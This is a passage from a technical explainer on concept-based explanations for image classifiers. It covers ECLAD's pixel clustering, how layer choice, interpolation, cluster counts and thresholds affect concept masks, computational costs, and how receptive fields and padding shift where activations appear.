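$$\lVert d - \gamma_j \rVert^2 = \lVert d \rVert^2 - 2\left( \gamma_j \cdot d - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \gamma_j \rVert^2 \right)$$

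The first term is the same for every centre, so the nearest centre is the one with the largest bracket. The bracket is a weighted sum of activations, with $\gamma_j$ as the weights, plus a constant, like the score of a position-by-position detector. For example, with two channels, a pixel with activations (3, 1) has a squared distance of 2 from a centre at (4, 0) and 10 from a centre at (0, 2). The brackets are 4 and 0, so the first centre has both the smaller distance and the larger bracket.

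Hariharan and colleagues had already used this kind of linearity to save computation. Since interpolation is also linear, one can compute the scores on the small grids and then enlarge the scores instead of the channels. For ten concepts on ResNet-18, this requires storing ten maps of the picture's size (about 2 MB) instead of 960 maps. The masks are the same, apart from rounding. The published version of ECLAD compares the full descriptors.

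Each pixel belongs to its nearest centre, so the masks cover the whole image without overlapping. If the shiny patch on the casting falls in the mask for "defect", the engineer learns that the network represents it more like a defect than like any of the other nine concepts, but not how much like a defect. A patch unlike anything in the clustered pictures also gets a label, and its mask looks no different, so keeping the distance to the nearest centre is useful too.

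### What a vector per pixel gains

ECLAD keeps positional information that is lost when each image is represented by a single vector. It also doesn't require the superpixels that ACE uses, so a concept's border can cross a patch of uniform colour if the activations change there.

It also runs each picture through the network only once to extract the concepts. When Posada-Moreno and colleagues ran ACE for comparison, they cut every picture into 15, 50 and then 80 segments. ACE filters out some segments and runs each remaining one through the network separately, so a single picture can take up to 145 passes. The same difference applies when locating concepts in a new picture. ConceptShap also needs only one pass for a new picture, but it has to train extra layers to get its concepts.

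ECLAD clusters the pixels of all classes together, so every class shares one set of concepts. ACE clusters each class separately, into 25 clusters in this comparison, so two classes with the same background could each produce a concept for it. ConceptShap also has a single set, but it learns concepts that preserve the classifier's accuracy. Posada-Moreno and colleagues point out that this can leave out things the network has learned, since recognising one of two classes is enough to tell them apart.

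Posada-Moreno and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on photographs of retinas, which doctors had sorted into five grades of diabetic retinopathy, and extracted one set of ten concepts for all five grades. By inspection, the most important concept covered micro-aneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), and the next two covered hard exudates (fatty deposits) and thin vessels. Specialists use the first two signs to make the diagnosis. They also look for haemorrhages, but no concept corresponded specifically to large ones. The extracted concepts alone don't show whether the network fails to distinguish large haemorrhages as a separate pattern or ten clusters were too few to separate them from something else.

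ECLAD needs only a single pass, but it uses more memory and must solve a much larger clustering problem. It was still the fastest of the three methods in the researchers' experiments, though they warn that clustering pixels can take more computation than clustering patches or pictures. They recommend it for tasks with fewer than about 20 classes, mainly because its importance score requires additional passes for every class. The 2023 follow-up keeps the descriptors, clustering and masks but replaces this score with one that takes less computation. It applies the method to textiles, carbon-fibre parts and solar modules.

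### What later methods changed

Several recent methods also group the activation vectors of individual positions but leave out the enlargement. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) describes one that uses a single feature extractor's vectors from all positions in all training pictures. It compresses them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, and then clusters them with k-means. Each grid position gets one cluster's label, so the map is as coarse as the grid, but its labels don't come from blended vectors.

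Clustering also works on transformers, a type of network that divides its input into tokens, such as small patches of a picture, and computes a vector for each. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) uses k-means as one of its methods for finding concepts without labels, with 1,000 clusters for token vectors and 50 for vectors that summarise the whole input. The researchers chose these numbers by experiment and explain that token vectors capture finer detail. ECLAD's ten clusters look very coarse by comparison, although its networks had much narrower tasks.

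K-means assigns each position to only one concept, so a position on a red triangle can't count towards both "red" and "triangle" unless a cluster happens to correspond to the combination. Other methods avoid this by giving each position a strength for every concept. *CPG-PAD* (2026), which detects attempts to fool biometric scanners, breaks down the activation vector at each position into coefficients for a fixed set of concept vectors. The coefficients for one concept, arranged on the grid, form its map. The method then rescales each map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a picture without the concept can still show a bright region, as with Zhou and colleagues' cut-off.

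*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) also maps coefficients by position, and it attaches a name such as "pointy ears" to each concept. Its evaluation covers 500 ImageNet classes on a ResNet-34. The method is called LAD, short for language-anchored decomposition, and is unrelated to local aggregated descriptors. *CFM* (2026) computes concept strengths with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a long list of strengths, most of them zero. It works on local features from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. According to the paper, one established way of obtaining such features gives noisy results, which makes the concepts worse.

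Activations can also replace the colour-based segmentation that ACE relies on. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) joins activations from a CNN and clusters them to divide a picture into superpixels.

Lambert, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering for Explainability*, cluster whole channels instead of positions. The last layer of their ResNet-50 variant has 2,048 channels on an 8 by 8 grid. They group the channels that are active in similar places, add up the channels in each group and enlarge the sum. The result shows where many filters respond together. But the method forms new groups for every picture, so "concept 3" in one picture may be unrelated to "concept 3" in the next.

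*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026), the most direct successor to ECLAD, comes from the same institute and adapts the method to signals that change over time, such as vibrations from a machine bearing. It uses one LAD for each time step instead of each pixel, and enlarges the activation maps only to the length of the longest map. Enlarging ResNet-18's maps only to the size of its largest, 56 by 56 positions, would cut the memory from 193 MB to 12 MB per picture.

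The clustering also has two stages. Minibatch k-means first produces many more small clusters than the expected number of concepts, and a second algorithm then merges them into concepts. The second algorithm chooses the number of concepts for which the merged groups are most clearly separated. A concept can therefore consist of several small clusters and have an irregular shape, whereas k-means alone tends to produce compact, round clusters.

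The larger change concerns the masks. Holzapfel and colleagues object that an enlarged map credits the spot directly below a grid position, although the activation there depends on the position's whole receptive field. They replace it with a score for how clearly the descriptor $z_t$ at time $t$ belongs to concept $k$:

$$\rho_k(t) = s(z_t, \mu_t) - \operatorname*{mean}_{\mu \notin C_k} s(z_t, \mu), \qquad s(z,\mu) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert z - \mu \rVert}$$

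Here $\mu_t$ is the nearest small-cluster centre, which belongs to concept $k$, and the mean is over the centres of all the other concepts. A descriptor at a distance of 1 from $\mu_t$ and 4 from every other concept's centres scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The method averages this score over the time steps that belong to the concept and computes its gradient with respect to the input signal. The mask marks the parts of the signal where a small increase would raise the score. It can therefore include a spike some distance from the time step whose descriptor the spike affected.

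On synthetic signals, the new method recovered the known patterns as well as existing methods did, including the time-series version of ECLAD, and was better at ranking them by importance. Holzapfel and colleagues tested only time series, so it is not known whether gradient masks would also improve on ECLAD's masks for pictures.

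## Choosing layers, upsampling, thresholds and the number of concepts

Users of ECLAD have to choose which layers to combine, how to upsample their activation maps and how many clusters to use. Methods that score every position also need a threshold to turn the scores into a mask. Different settings can produce quite different masks for the same network and picture, and each setting tends to cause particular faults.

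### Which layers to join

Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested ECLAD's settings in an ablation study, changing one at a time to see what difference it made. They used a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121, each trained on photographs of leather and on ABplus, a collection of generated pictures. Every ABplus picture contains either a letter A with an aluminium-foil texture or a green B, and the network has to tell the two classes apart. Solid-coloured symbols, such as an asterisk or an X, appear in both classes and are irrelevant to the answer. The researchers picked eight evenly spaced layers in each network and ran ECLAD on different subsets of them.

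Nearly all the published plots come from the DenseNet-121 on ABplus, which the researchers describe as representative. They show each concept's importance and its distance from the nearest known component of the pictures. There are no average scores for each setting, so the study is a better guide to the kinds of fault to expect than to their size.

Clusters from the first of the eight layers alone picked out edges, textures and colours, while those from the third alone mixed yellow, green and black edges together. The sixth and eighth layers gave more abstract concepts but missed the plus signs and asterisks. Their masks also had halos, spreading past the letters into the background around them.

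A halo can form because a deep grid position just outside the letter still responds to some of the letter's pixels, and enlarging the map spreads that response over dozens of pixels. An early layer responds quite differently to green paint and to the background texture, so adding its channels moves a background pixel further from the cluster centre for "B", which can be enough to put the pixel in another cluster.

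Joining the second, fourth, sixth and eighth layers gave separate concepts for A, B, the asterisk and the plus sign. Runs with two or three layers still found the most important concepts, but they put X and A in the same cluster and produced concepts for plain edges. Posada-Moreno and colleagues suggest that the network distinguishes X from A in middle layers that these runs left out. If so, a different choice of two or three layers might have worked, and the number of layers matters less than these runs suggest. With four layers, the B still had a slight halo, which disappeared as they added more. They settled on four to balance this improvement against the extra computation.

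Adding early layers also has a drawback, though. *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) presents NAVE, which also clusters joined activations with k-means. The researchers tested it on a ResNet-50, which has four main blocks of layers, like ResNet-18. Using the last three blocks gave more detailed maps than using the last one or two, but they recommend using only the last two for a network of this size.

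One of their tests supports this advice. They trained a separate classifier to predict a picture's class from the share of the picture that each cluster covered. On CUB200, a collection of bird photographs, its accuracy was 54.6 per cent with three blocks, 66.0 per cent with two and 61.6 per cent with one. The shares don't record where the clusters are, so the test measures how well the clusters predict the class. An analyst who wants sharp borders may need different layers from one who wants informative concepts.

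### Balancing the layers

Joining several layers only helps if each of them has some influence on the clustering. ECLAD's formula does not rescale the layers, and the rest of the paper adds no such step. (The researchers released their code, so anyone reproducing the results can check whether it does the same.)

Without rescaling, a layer's expected share of the squared distance between two pixels drawn at random is

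$$\frac{V_l}{\sum_m V_m}, \qquad V_l = \sum_{k \in l} \operatorname{Var}(A_k)$$

where the variance of each channel is taken over all pixels in a sample of pictures. The last stage of ResNet-18, with 512 of the 960 channels, accounts for just over half of the distance if all channels vary equally, and for 82 per cent if its own channels have twice the standard deviation of the others. If instead the 64 channels of the first stage have five times the standard deviation of the rest, they account for 64 per cent.

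The four layers that Posada-Moreno and colleagues list for DenseNet-121 have a different balance of channels. Of the 928 channels, the third layer has 512 and the last has only 32. The same method can therefore give the coarsest grid a large influence in one network and almost none in another, which may partly explain differences between the two networks' masks.

The masks give some clues about which layers dominate. If the last stage dominates, they look like smooth blobs that ignore visible borders. They follow every change of texture or colour when the early layers dominate, and one object breaks up into many concepts.

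NAVE rescales its layers in two steps. It first divides each layer's vector at each position by its length, so that every layer contributes a vector of length 1 however many channels it has. It then multiplies that vector by $C_{\min}/(1 + C_l)$, where $C_l$ is the layer's number of channels and $C_{\min}$ is that of the earliest chosen layer. The last three blocks of ResNet-50 have 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, so the factors are about 1, ½ and ¼. The squared lengths are then about 1, ¼ and 1/16, and the earliest block accounts for about 76 per cent of their total. The first step already balances the layers, so the second gives the earliest layer more weight than the others, although Boubekki and colleagues intend the two steps to balance them.

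Their results are consistent with this. They repeated the classifier test on STL10, a collection of object photographs, using three blocks. Accuracy was 90.2 per cent with the division alone, 86.2 per cent with both steps and 88.2 per cent with neither. With two blocks, the division alone was again best, but by only half a percentage point. Again, the test does not measure whether the masks are in the right place.

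Dividing by length discards how strongly a layer responds, which is a drawback for locating concepts. Faint noise on plain metal ends up with the same length as a strong response to a scratch. An alternative is to divide all of a layer's values by $\sqrt{V_l}$, a single number measured once. This gives each layer the same expected share of the squared distance and keeps strong responses stronger than weak ones.

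### Enlarging the maps

Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared bilinear interpolation with nearest interpolation, which copies the value of the closest grid position, and bicubic interpolation, which fits a smooth curve through sixteen positions. They found concepts for A, B and the plus sign with all three methods. The coarser methods gave rougher boundaries, but the researchers saw no other effect on either the DenseNet-121 or a ResNet-18.

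Interpolating between two neighbouring positions can still add a concept that is present at neither. Suppose a layer has one channel, with the value 0 at one position and 10 at the next, 32 pixels away, and the cluster centres are at 0, 5 and 10. Bilinear interpolation makes the values rise steadily from 0 to 10 between the two positions, so the pixels near the middle are closest to the centre at 5.

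| Pixels, counted from the first position | Interpolated values | Nearest centre | Number of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | below 2.5 | 0 | 8 |
| 9 to 24 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 5 | 16 |
| 25 to 32 | above 7.5 | 10 | 8 |

Half the pixels are assigned to the centre at 5. If 0 stands for plain metal, 5 for machining marks and 10 for a scratch, the map shows a 16-pixel-wide band of machining marks beside the scratch, where the network detected none. Nearest-neighbour interpolation would label 16 pixels as metal and 16 as scratch.

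With more channels, the third centre has to lie roughly between the other two for this to happen. If two neighbouring positions sit exactly on the centres $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$, a third centre $\gamma_c$ captures some of the pixels between them when it is closer to their midpoint than they are:

$$\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_a + \gamma_b) - \gamma_c \right\rVert < \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \gamma_a - \gamma_b \rVert$$

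Ten concepts give only 360 combinations to check. The condition is exact for a single layer but only a warning for joined layers, because the early layers change over much shorter distances than the deep ones.

K-means can also create the middle centre, because the blended pixels are among the vectors it clusters. A concept that appears only as a thin ring around other concepts probably comes from these blended pixels. In the ablation's example pictures, a reader could easily mistake such a ring for a rough boundary.

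Labelling the grid positions before enlarging them avoids the problem. Each concept then has a small map of ones and zeros. The analyst enlarges these maps by bilinear interpolation and gives each pixel to the concept with the highest value. In the example, the border falls halfway between the two positions and the centre at 5 gets no pixels. Joined layers need a common grid before they can be labelled, and NAVE uses the grid of the earliest chosen layer. The deeper maps still have to be enlarged to fit that grid, so some blending remains unless the analyst uses nearest-neighbour interpolation for that step.

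### How many concepts to ask for

The ablation compared 5, 10, 20 and 50 clusters. With 5, A and B each had a concept, but X, the plus sign and the asterisk shared one. With 10, those three symbols became separate concepts. With 20 and 50, ECLAD split the letters into pieces, and with 50 the centre of the B and its surroundings became separate concepts. The pieces of important letters still received the highest importance scores, so a list of the top concepts may consist largely of fragments of one object.

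Splitting an object between concepts also lowers the score of masks that are otherwise correct. If two concepts each cover a different half of the B and nothing else, each has an IoU of 0.5 with the letter, although together they match it perfectly. An analyst can fix this by merging the masks. Having too few clusters is harder to fix, because separating the asterisk from the X requires clustering again. This is a reason to start with too many clusters and merge them afterwards, as CENDRe does for time series.

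Boubekki and colleagues suggest choosing the number of concepts with the elbow method. The analyst runs k-means with increasing numbers of clusters, plots the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster centres, and picks the point after which the total falls only slowly. This works poorly for small defects such as pinholes. They hardly affect the total, so the curve may flatten long before they get their own concept.

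There may also be no single right number of concepts. Boubekki and colleagues clustered a transformer's activations for a portrait of a woman with flowers. Three clusters were enough to separate her hair from the flowers, and ten also separated the upper flowers from the lower ones. In their industrial follow-up to ECLAD, Posada-Moreno and colleagues asked for ten concepts in carbon-fibre textiles, and the two most important both showed folds, running in different directions. An inspector looking for folds would merge these two concepts, but someone studying the network would keep them separate, since the split suggests that the network represents folds differently depending on their angle.

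The researchers set the number of concepts to 20 for woven glass-fibre samples in six classes. Five concepts matched features a human expert looks for, such as punctures and broken threads. The other 15 covered various parts of the pictures and had importance scores below 0.01. These extra concepts did little harm here because their low scores made them easy to ignore.

### No option for "none of these"

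ECLAD assigns every pixel to a cluster, however many clusters the analyst chooses. If the centres are at 0, 5 and 10, a pixel with the value 40 gets the same label as a pixel with the value 10, even though it is 30 away from the nearest centre and the centres span only 10.

This makes it harder to interpret concepts that appear in unexpected places. In the glass-fibre pictures, the puncture concept also appeared where thread breakages began, and the breakage concept appeared next to punctures. Posada-Moreno and colleagues take this as confirmation that punctures can cause breakages. But the method has to assign damaged fabric beside a puncture to one of the 20 clusters, and "breakage" may simply have been the closest. In the carbon-fibre pictures, the gap concept appeared in samples labelled as normal, and the researchers report that some of these did contain gaps. So a surprising mask is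 a good reason to look at the picture again, but it is weak evidence by itself.

The distance to the nearest centre helps to separate the two cases. One simple rule is to record, for each cluster, the distance $r_j$ that 99 per cent of its pixels do not exceed when the concepts are extracted, and to leave a new pixel unlabelled if it is further away:

$$\text{label}(d) = \begin{cases} j & \text{if } \lVert d - \gamma_j \rVert \le r_j \\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } \gamma_j \text{ is the nearest centre}$$

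The rule leaves about 1 per cent of familiar pixels unlabelled, and a stricter limit would leave more. If the shiny patch in the engineer's misclassified casting lies well within the distance limit for "defect", the network represents it much as it represents real defects, which would help explain the error. If the patch lies far outside the limit, "defect" is only the closest of ten poor matches. The rule cannot detect unfamiliar content that the network represents like familiar content, but the label then still correctly describes the network's response.

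### Where to cut off a score

Methods that produce a separate score map for each concept can leave a pixel unlabelled, but they need a cut-off. Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20 per cent of a map's maximum. *Deep Descriptor Transforming for Image Co-Localization* (2017) describes an earlier method, SCDA, which adds up all the channels at each position and marks the positions where the sum exceeds the mean of these sums.

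Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, keep the pixels whose score is above the 80th percentile. They do not say whether they compute the percentile separately for each map or across a collection of maps, and the two methods can give very different results.

In this made-up example, three pictures have 100 grid positions each. The concept covers 40 positions in the first picture and 2 in the second, and it is absent from the third. Scores are spread evenly between 6 and 10 on the concept and between 0 and 2 elsewhere. The table shows roughly how many positions each rule marks.

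| Rule | Concept covers 40 | Concept covers 2 | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off of 5 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 per cent of the map's maximum | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Mean of the map | 40 | 44 | 50 |
| 80th percentile of each map | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 80th percentile of all three maps | 44 | 9 | 7 |

The fixed cut-off works perfectly only because the example was built around it. Doubling the length of the concept vector would double every score, and a cut-off that suits one concept may mark everything or nothing for another. Fixed cut-offs work best when the scores share a common scale, as when Elisha and colleagues divide them by a reference peak.

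A percentile threshold computed separately for each map always marks the same area, so the mask is too small for large objects, too large for small ones, and marks something even when the concept is absent. This does little harm when the masks only illustrate pictures in which the concept is known to be strong. Computing the percentile over the whole collection lets the marked area vary between pictures but still fixes the total. In the example, the concept covers 14 per cent of all positions, so marking the top 14 per cent would have been correct.

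When single channels are used as detectors, each needs its own cut-off, because some channels have much larger values than others. Setting each cut-off at a quantile of the channel's values over the whole collection solves this. But if every channel marks its top 1 per cent, a channel for sky and a channel for pinholes will mark the same total area, even if there is far more sky. The mask for a large object then typically covers only the part with the highest activations.

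The cut-off rule can also affect comparisons between methods. To get masks from ConceptShap, Posada-Moreno and colleagues cut its maps at the mean, which they found worked well compared with fixed cut-offs. If they took the mean of each picture separately, ConceptShap's masks would cover a large part of every picture that lacks the concept, and its vectors would seem worse at locating concepts than they are. If outlines exist for even a few pictures, it is fairer to choose each method's cut-off on those pictures and use it for the rest.

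### What extraction and location cost

ECLAD's appendix divides the computation required by ECLAD, ACE and ConceptShap into three tasks. A pass means running one picture or segment through the network.

| Task | ECLAD | ACE | ConceptShap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding concepts | One pass per picture, plus clustering of pixels | Three segmentations and 15 to 145 passes per picture, plus clustering of segments | Repeated passes over all pictures to train extra layers |
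| Scoring importance | One pass and one gradient per picture and class | Many linear classifiers per concept | Repeated retraining of extra layers |
| Locating concepts in a new picture | One pass | Three segmentations and 15 to 145 passes | One pass |

For a task with two classes and 200 pictures per class, ECLAD needs 400 passes to find the concepts, then 800 passes and 800 gradient computations to score them. ACE repeats its importance test 50 times for each of its 25 clusters per class, so it trains 2,500 linear classifiers for the two classes. ConceptShap estimates importance from 100 random samples per concept, or 1,000 for ten concepts. If 60 pictures are set aside for validation and each sample needs only one round of retraining, the scoring alone takes 180,000 passes.

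Running time depends on more than the number of passes. ACE was the slowest of the three methods, even though Posada-Moreno and colleagues ran it on only 20 images per class. Its segmentation and clustering ran on the CPU, which slowed it considerably, whereas ConceptShap could do its retraining on a GPU. The paper ranks the methods by speed but gives no times, so the size of the differences is unclear.

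For 1,000 classes, ECLAD needs 1,001 passes per picture, but 1,000 of them are used only for the importance scores, so someone who only wants to locate concepts can skip them. The importance score in the industrial follow-up takes less computation, with one evaluation per picture. Posada-Moreno and colleagues state there that the original score needed one evaluation for every combination of concept and class, but the first paper gives one per class. One per class is enough, because the gradients for a class are the same whichever concept's mask is applied to them afterwards. For ten concepts, the follow-up therefore overstates the reduction in evaluations tenfold.

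The main extra computation in locating concepts is comparing pixels with centres. On ResNet-18, comparing 50,176 descriptors of 960 values with ten centres takes about 480 million multiplications per picture. The same comparison on the 56 by 56 grid of the first stage would take 30 million.

Memory use grows quickly with picture size. The follow-up used glass-fibre pictures of 512 by 512 pixels in batches of eight, which gives 2.1 million descriptors per batch. With the DenseNet-121 layers from the first paper, these descriptors would take up 7.8 GB. Halving the height and width of the pictures would cut this to a quarter, but would also shrink a ten-pixel puncture to five pixels.

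## Checking which pixels an activation depends on

Most of the maps described so far treat the activations at a grid position as describing the pixels beneath it, although the position's receptive field is much wider. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out which pixels could have affected a response, but finding the ones that did requires experiments on the picture.

### The receptive field, layer by layer

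A filter in a network's second layer reads several positions of the first layer, each of which has already read a patch of the image. The receptive field therefore widens with every layer, by the filter's width minus one, multiplied by the distance in pixels between the positions it reads. If layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ and moves them $s_l$ positions at a time (its stride), a position in layer $L$ has a field of width

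$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives this formula and provides software that applies it. ResNet-18 starts with a convolution of width 7 and a pooling layer of width 3, and each of its four stages has four convolutions of width 3. The first convolution in stages 2, 3 and 4 has a stride of 2, so its input is still on the finer grid of the previous stage.

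| Layers | Filter width | Distance between positions read | Pixels added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Stage 1, all four | 3 | 4 | 4 × 8 | 43 |
| Stage 2, first | 3 | 4 | 8 | 51 |
| Stage 2, other three | 3 | 8 | 3 × 16 | 99 |
| Stage 3, first | 3 | 8 | 16 | 115 |
| Stage 3, other three | 3 | 16 | 3 × 32 | 211 |
| Stage 4, first | 3 | 16 | 32 | 243 |
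| Stage 4, other three | 3 | 32 | 3 × 64 | 435 |

At the end of the last stage, the receptive field is almost twice as wide as the 224-pixel picture, so 36 of the 49 positions can depend on every pixel. The other 13, in the top row and the left column, miss only a strip six pixels wide at the opposite edge. The architecture therefore allows a high score in one corner to come from the other side of the picture.

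ResNets also have shortcut connections that skip layers. In ResNet-18, the paths through these shortcuts have smaller receptive fields with the same centre, so the longest path sets the width. For ResNet-50, which has 3, 4, 6 and 3 convolutions of width 3 in its stages, the formula gives 11 + 3 × 8 + 4 × 16 + 6 × 32 + 3 × 64 = 483, which matches the value that Araujo and colleagues list.

These widths are correct only if no layer shares information across the whole grid. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel. In a finished network the scaling factors are constants and don't change the receptive field. During training they depend on all the layer's activations, so every position depends on the entire image. Tests of location should therefore be run with the software's training mode off. *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) describes a similar leak in normalisation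 layers that pool over positions, where a change at one position alters the scaling and therefore the activations everywhere else.

### The pixels that count most

The formula gives the theoretical receptive field, which includes every pixel with any influence on the activation. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that most of the influence comes from a much smaller area around the centre. This is because pixels near the centre reach the output by many more paths than pixels at the edge. For example, if three one-dimensional layers each add up three neighbouring values, the output depends on seven inputs, which reach it by 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths.

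With more layers, these numbers approach a bell curve. For $n$ layers with equal weights and filters of width $k$, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2 - 1)}{12}}$$

With 24 layers of width 3, the standard deviation is 4 pixels and the theoretical field is 49 pixels wide. With 96 layers, the figures are 8 and 193. Quadrupling the depth almost quadruples the theoretical field but only doubles the effective one.

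To measure the effective field, Luo and colleagues set the gradient to 1 at the centre of the output and to 0 everywhere else, then propagated it back through the network to the image. The resulting gradient at each pixel shows how strongly a tiny change in that pixel would change the central output. In their tests of the theory, they counted a pixel as part of the effective field if its gradient was more than about 4.5 per cent of the gradient at the centre.

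They also measured a ResNet trained to label street scenes, whose theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards. If the last stage of ResNet-18 had the same ratio of effective to theoretical width after training, its effective field would be about 130 pixels, or four grid cells, across. This is only a guess from a different network, but it suggests that a typical response depends on an area several cells wide, though not on the whole picture.

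*Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports similar gradient measurements for ResNet-50, in which the effective field roughly doubled in size from one stage to the next. The distance between grid positions also doubles, so the field stays about the same size in grid cells. Not all papers use the term "effective receptive field" this way. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses it for the whole area that could influence a position.

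### Half a grid cell out of place

If the influence is concentrated at the centre of the field, a map should place each activation there. Araujo and colleagues give the centre as

$$c = uS - P + \frac{r - 1}{2}$$

where $u$ is the grid position counted from zero, $S$ is the distance between positions in pixels, and $P$ is the total padding on the left, also in pixels. (Padding is a border of zeros that layers add so that filters can be applied at the edges.) For the last stage of ResNet-18, $S$ is 32, $P$ is 217 and $r$ is 435. The padding exactly cancels the last term and leaves $c = 32u$, so the seven columns have their centres at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192. This is an instance of a general rule in the same paper: with odd filter widths and symmetric padding of $(k-1)/2$ in every layer, the centres fall at 0, $S$, $2S$ and so on.

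Ordinary bilinear upsampling instead places each value at the center of its own 32-pixel block, so the seven columns fall at 15.5, 47.5, 79.5 and so on up to 207.5. The map is therefore 15.5 pixels too far to the right and 15.5 pixels too low, and the peak for a pinhole ten pixels across would miss the pinhole. In the earlier stages, the shifts are 1.5, 3.5 and 7.5 pixels.

The different shifts also affect ECLAD's descriptors. In the descriptor for pixel 100 in a row, the values from ResNet-18's four stages have receptive fields centred at 98.5, 96.5, 92.5 and 84.5. The deepest stage's field is therefore centred 14 pixels to the left of the first stage's.

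The size of the error depends on the network. The table gives the centre of the first column in the last grid, for pictures 224 pixels wide. The values for ResNet-50, VGG-16 and MobileNet follow from the receptive fields and padding that Araujo and colleagues list, and the other two values follow from those networks' standard layer settings.

| Network | Centre of first column | Where upsampling places it | Shift to the right |
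|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 15.5 | 13.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| VGG-16 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| MobileNet | 31 | 15.5 | −15.5 |

VGG-16 has no error because it shrinks its grids by pooling blocks of 2 by 2 positions without padding. MobileNet's error has the opposite sign because the library that Araujo and colleagues used pads the strided layers only on the right and bottom. DenseNet-121's shift is too small to explain the halos in ECLAD's ablation study.

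The correction is to read the value for pixel $x$ from the grid at $(x - c_0)/S$, where $c_0$ is the centre of the first column. In ResNet-18, pixels beyond 192 take the last column's value. Another common setting aligns the outermost columns with the outermost pixels, which is correct at the left edge of ResNet-18's map but 31 pixels off at the right edge.

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, derive a related error for game-playing agents. Without padding, the grid covers slightly less than the whole picture, and stretching it to full size moves every position after the first. For an 84-pixel frame, filters 8 pixels wide and a stride of 4, the last position ends up 3.8 pixels too far to the right. The position of a field's centre depends on padding and stride, not on overlap, which makes the field wider. VGG-16's centres, for example, are in the right place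 even though its filters overlap. Pham and Cangelosi nevertheless describe such displacement as unavoidable when filters overlap, and their own agent begins with filters that don't.

Training could also compensate for some of the shift, because filters can learn larger weights on one side than the other. One can check this by pasting a small example of the concept onto a plain background and moving it right one pixel at a time. If the first two columns of ResNet-18 respond most strongly at pixels 0 and 32, their scores should be equal when the example reaches pixel 16. If training has moved these points to 15.5 and 47.5, the scores should be equal near pixel 31.5.

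### Do activations stay in place?

Effective fields are usually averages over many inputs, often for the central position only. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) looked at individual pictures and at positions across the grid. They chose one position in a network's final 7 by 7 activation map and used the gradient to alter the picture in up to 500 small steps, to push all the activations at that position towards zero. The position was most sensitive to the pixels that changed most.

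In a photograph of a bear, some positions in a ResNet-101's activations depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In the shallowest of three face-recognition networks, each position depended on a fairly fixed area. In the two deeper networks, the areas grew and moved, and positions in the top row depended on the middle of the face.

Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarged activation maps are unreliable for deep networks. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, and they did not measure how far or how often the areas moved. The face networks also differ from ordinary classifiers because they flatten the final map and give each position its own weights. Portraits in these collections are aligned, so the top row of the map usually lies over hair or background, and training may have made those positions more useful by making them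 depend on the face. The test also covers all the channels at a position, whereas a concept vector uses a weighted combination of them, which may depend on a smaller area. Applying the same procedure to the concept's score instead of the full set of activations would show whether it does.

### Position information from the borders

A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so its response to a pattern should be the same wherever the pattern appears. Padding breaks this rule because filters at the edge of the picture also read the added zeros. Later layers can spread the difference inwards. In the last stage of ResNet-18, every position's receptive field extends past the left and top edges of the picture.

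Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested how much information about position a trained network contains. They kept the weights of a VGG16 and a ResNet-152 fixed and joined the activations from five depths. They then trained a single convolutional layer on these activations to produce an image that gets steadily brighter from left to right, whatever the picture shows. On photographs, the output's rank correlation with the correct image was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. The same layer trained directly on the pixels scored 0.01.

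The networks also scored 0.75 and 0.99 on black pictures, which contain no information about position. When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG16, its correlation on photographs fell to 0.38, though part of that drop may instead have occurred because the network had been trained with padding. According to *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), padding with zeros adds more position information than padding that repeats or mirrors the picture.

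This can affect concept maps. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained concept vectors on a ResNet-50 and found that the map for "building" often lit up in an upper corner of the picture. They suspect that the vector responds to sky because sky suggests an outdoor picture. But a response to sky should cover all of it, so they think padding may explain why only the corner lights up. Vectors with the same weights at every position were much less prone to the problem.

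Sharing weights may not completely remove dependence on position. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that position information remains even when a network averages each channel over the grid, because different channels encode different positions. A vector that gives weight to a channel active mainly in the corners will favour corners. A quick check is to compute the concept map for a plain grey picture. The picture has no pattern, so any pattern in the map comes from the network and the vector.

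### Replacing the region and its surroundings

Replacing part of the picture and running the network again tests directly whether that part produced the response. If $m(x)$ is the concept's score at the marked position in picture $x$, the two quantities to compare are

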